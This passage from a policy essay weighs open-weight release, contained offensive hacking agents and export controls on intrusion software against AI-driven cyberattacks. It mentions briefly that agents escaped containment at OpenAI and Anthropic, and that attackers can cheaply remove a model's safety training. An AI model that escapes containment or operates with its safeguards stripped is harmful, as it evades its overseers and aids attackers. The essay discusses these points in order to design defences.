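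Defenders who want open models reply that a gatekeeper can fail them when they most need help, as happened to Hugging Face's responders. Vetting people in advance answers much of this objection, but it does not help a company that first needs access during an attack or whose country the gatekeeper distrusts. A more basic difficulty is that general-purpose models have offensive abilities too. In the trial by Luo and colleagues, models that were better in general were also better at breaking into servers, and Z.ai says that GLM-5.3's cyber skills emerged during general training. A rule that closed every model with offensive abilities would soon close every good model, including those that Happe and colleagues want defenders to have.

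One argument for open release is that it gives companies more independence. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that a company can run an open model on private code that it may not send to an outside provider. The company also relies less on a handful of suppliers, and AISI adds that no provider can change or withdraw the model. It is less certain that the company saves money, because it has to pay for hardware and engineers, and a cheap model that reports many false vulnerabilities can cost more in checking than it saves in fees. Supporters also argue that more researchers can examine an open model and use it to find weaknesses.

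*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) answers that open models favour attackers and that nobody can recall them. The second point is hard to dispute. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten access the same day, which is impossible once a model's weights are public. It is less clear whether open models favour attackers. Lbath and colleagues found 2.3 times as many disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026 as in 2025, but no noticeable change so far in the time between disclosure and attack. This mildly supports open release, although the most capable open models have been available for only a few months.

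The danger an open release adds depends on what attackers can already download, so open releases should not all be treated alike. Releasing the weights of a model slightly worse than GLM-5.3 would give attackers almost nothing new, while releasing those of GPT-6.2 Astra tomorrow would give them a great deal.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose a third policy in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They start from the premise that an attack is profitable when its chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost of an attempt. A cheap agent can therefore fail nearly every time and still make money.

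AISI's cost figures show how strong this effect can be. One long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model. If each success earned $10,000, an attacker who paid only for the model would break even with one success in 118 attempts using Claude, or one in 8,400 using DeepSeek. However, DeepSeek's model got less far into the network, so its lower price would not translate fully into profit.

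Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders should build strong offensive agents before criminals do. Developers would train the agents on cyber ranges, where success is easy to measure because an exploit either works or fails. They would test each version and assign it to a tier that determines where it may operate. The offensive agents would stay inside isolated ranges that record every action. Developers would turn the agents' discoveries into patches and tests, and use the records to train separate agents that only detect, explain and repair weaknesses. They would release only these defensive agents to the public.

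The plan depends on containment, and the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic have made containment look harder. Zhuo and colleagues would also be training agents to be even better at breaking into systems. A range with no route to the internet would help, but both companies thought their agents were contained.

A defensive agent may also end up helping attackers. Lbath and colleagues note that finding and confirming vulnerabilities serves attackers and defenders alike, while patching is mainly defensive. An agent that finds a flaw in Ashby's booking software and explains its cause has done much of an attacker's work. If the agent's weights are open, somebody can also retrain it. Zhuo and colleagues criticize existing safeguards because attackers can cheaply undo a model's safety training, and the same criticism applies to their own defensive agents. Releasing only finished patches and tests would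 be safer than releasing the agents, although a patch can also show an attacker where the flaw was.

The plan does not provide for Petrie's work, because an agent confined to a range cannot test Ashby's network and a defensive agent would not show how far an attacker could get with a stored password. Zhuo and colleagues also suggest system-level access control to limit deep attack capabilities to authorised users. That would let her work, but it is another form of structured access, so it would still require establishing who she is and what she may attack.

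The most workable policy probably combines parts of all three. Developers can restrict a new model while it is well ahead of open models, give vetted testers and software makers early access, and use the contained agents to find flaws in widely used software during that time. Open release does much less harm once open models have caught up and the repairs are in place.

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks may be enough to find serious flaws in popular software, but very few makers repair them that fast. A four-month delay would cover the median repair time that Lbath and colleagues found. A company that waited that long would lose customers to rivals, so none is likely to do it unless its competitors do too.

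### Export controls on intrusion software

Governments have tried to control the export of hacking tools. The main forum is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement through which 42 states now coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Members agree on lists of items to control, and each government applies the lists through its own laws, as Rapid7's *Wassenaar Arrangement Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) explains.

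In 2013 the members added a rule on "intrusion software". *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026), published by the peace research institute SIPRI, describes this as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections in order to extract or change data remotely, or in some cases take control. According to the guide, the rule applies to systems, programs and technology "specially designed" to generate, command or deliver such software. Spyware was the obvious target, but the description also fits much of what a red team uses. If Petrie's firm sent its custom tools to a colleague abroad, it might need a licence.

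Security researchers objected that the rule would hinder routine work such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders and taking part in international bug bounties. Bug-bounty platforms and large technology companies also opposed it, and the backlash lasted from 2015 to 2017. Happe and colleagues report that the United States declined to apply the rule as first written and that its scope was narrowed to allow harmless security work. One government official told Bromley and Brockmann that the controls cover exploits unless they are part of vulnerability disclosure, the process of identifying and reporting flaws. People in the industry still complain that the wording may cover penetration-testing tools and techniques.

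The European Union made the Wassenaar lists directly binding on its members through its dual-use rules, now Regulation 2021/821. Article 5 adds a "catch-all" control for unlisted surveillance products. It applies if a product is designed specifically for covert surveillance of people and the exporter or a government has reason to think it may be used for repression or serious human rights violations. Bromley and Brockmann found no report of any member state using this control. It would rarely cover a penetration-testing agent, whose purpose is to get into computers, not to watch people.

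Britain's catch-all control has been more useful. Since 2022 it has covered unlisted items that military, police or intelligence bodies in embargoed countries may use, and an official told Bromley and Brockmann that it has captured exports of surveillance technology. It is easier to apply because exporters usually know more about who a customer is than about what the customer will do. But the control requires a customer, and the developer of an open-weight model does not know who will download it.

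China's draft AI export rules of October 2026 list 23 technologies, including some that involve models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreign customers could still use one through a website or app. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry says one of its aims is to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

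This draft could affect open-weight models more than any Western rule, because the leading ones are Chinese. The exemption is realistic, since an export ban on GLM-5.2 would not remove the copies already on people's computers. The draft's effect will depend on how China treats a model that is about to become public. If the simplified licence includes a real assessment of the model's cyber abilities, it could delay a dangerous release at the last point when delay is possible. If the licence is a formality, the draft will mostly restrict companies that keep their models closed.

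### What the history suggests for rules on agents

Happe and colleagues conclude from the Wassenaar dispute that export controls should explicitly exempt research, define the controlled items narrowly, and be drafted with security experts. These measures would have prevented much of the trouble after 2013. But a narrow technical definition is easier to avoid. Bromley and Brockmann mention reports of companies exporting forensic tools without a licence because the tools fell just outside the listed standards.

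Agents make the problem of definition worse. The 2013 wording would probably not cover a model like GLM-5.3, which writes exploits but was not specially designed for intrusion. It might cover the harness that Petrie's firm built around the model, although most of the ability comes from the model. A rule on agents would need a threshold based on what a model can do with a good harness, and governments would have to update it often, since a level of ability that only closed models reach today may be freely available next year.

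Remote access is another gap in export controls, because states disagree on whether letting a foreign customer use software on a cloud server counts as an export, and on who the exporter is. A foreign criminal could rent a hosted agent and use it against Ashby without any controlled software crossing a border. For hosted agents, the provider's duty to know its customers would therefore be more useful than an export licence.

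Some agentic penetration testing looks more like a service than a product. Bromley and Brockmann describe a similar difficulty with hackers for hire, who may attack a foreign target without exporting anything. One official told them that other laws might suit such services better, and they point to Switzerland, which has a licensing system for private security firms. A similar licence for firms that sell agentic penetration tests could require written permission from every client and a log of every test. Petrie's firm could meet those conditions with the rules of engagement it already signs. A firm that attacked companies without their consent would risk losing its licence as well as being prosecuted.
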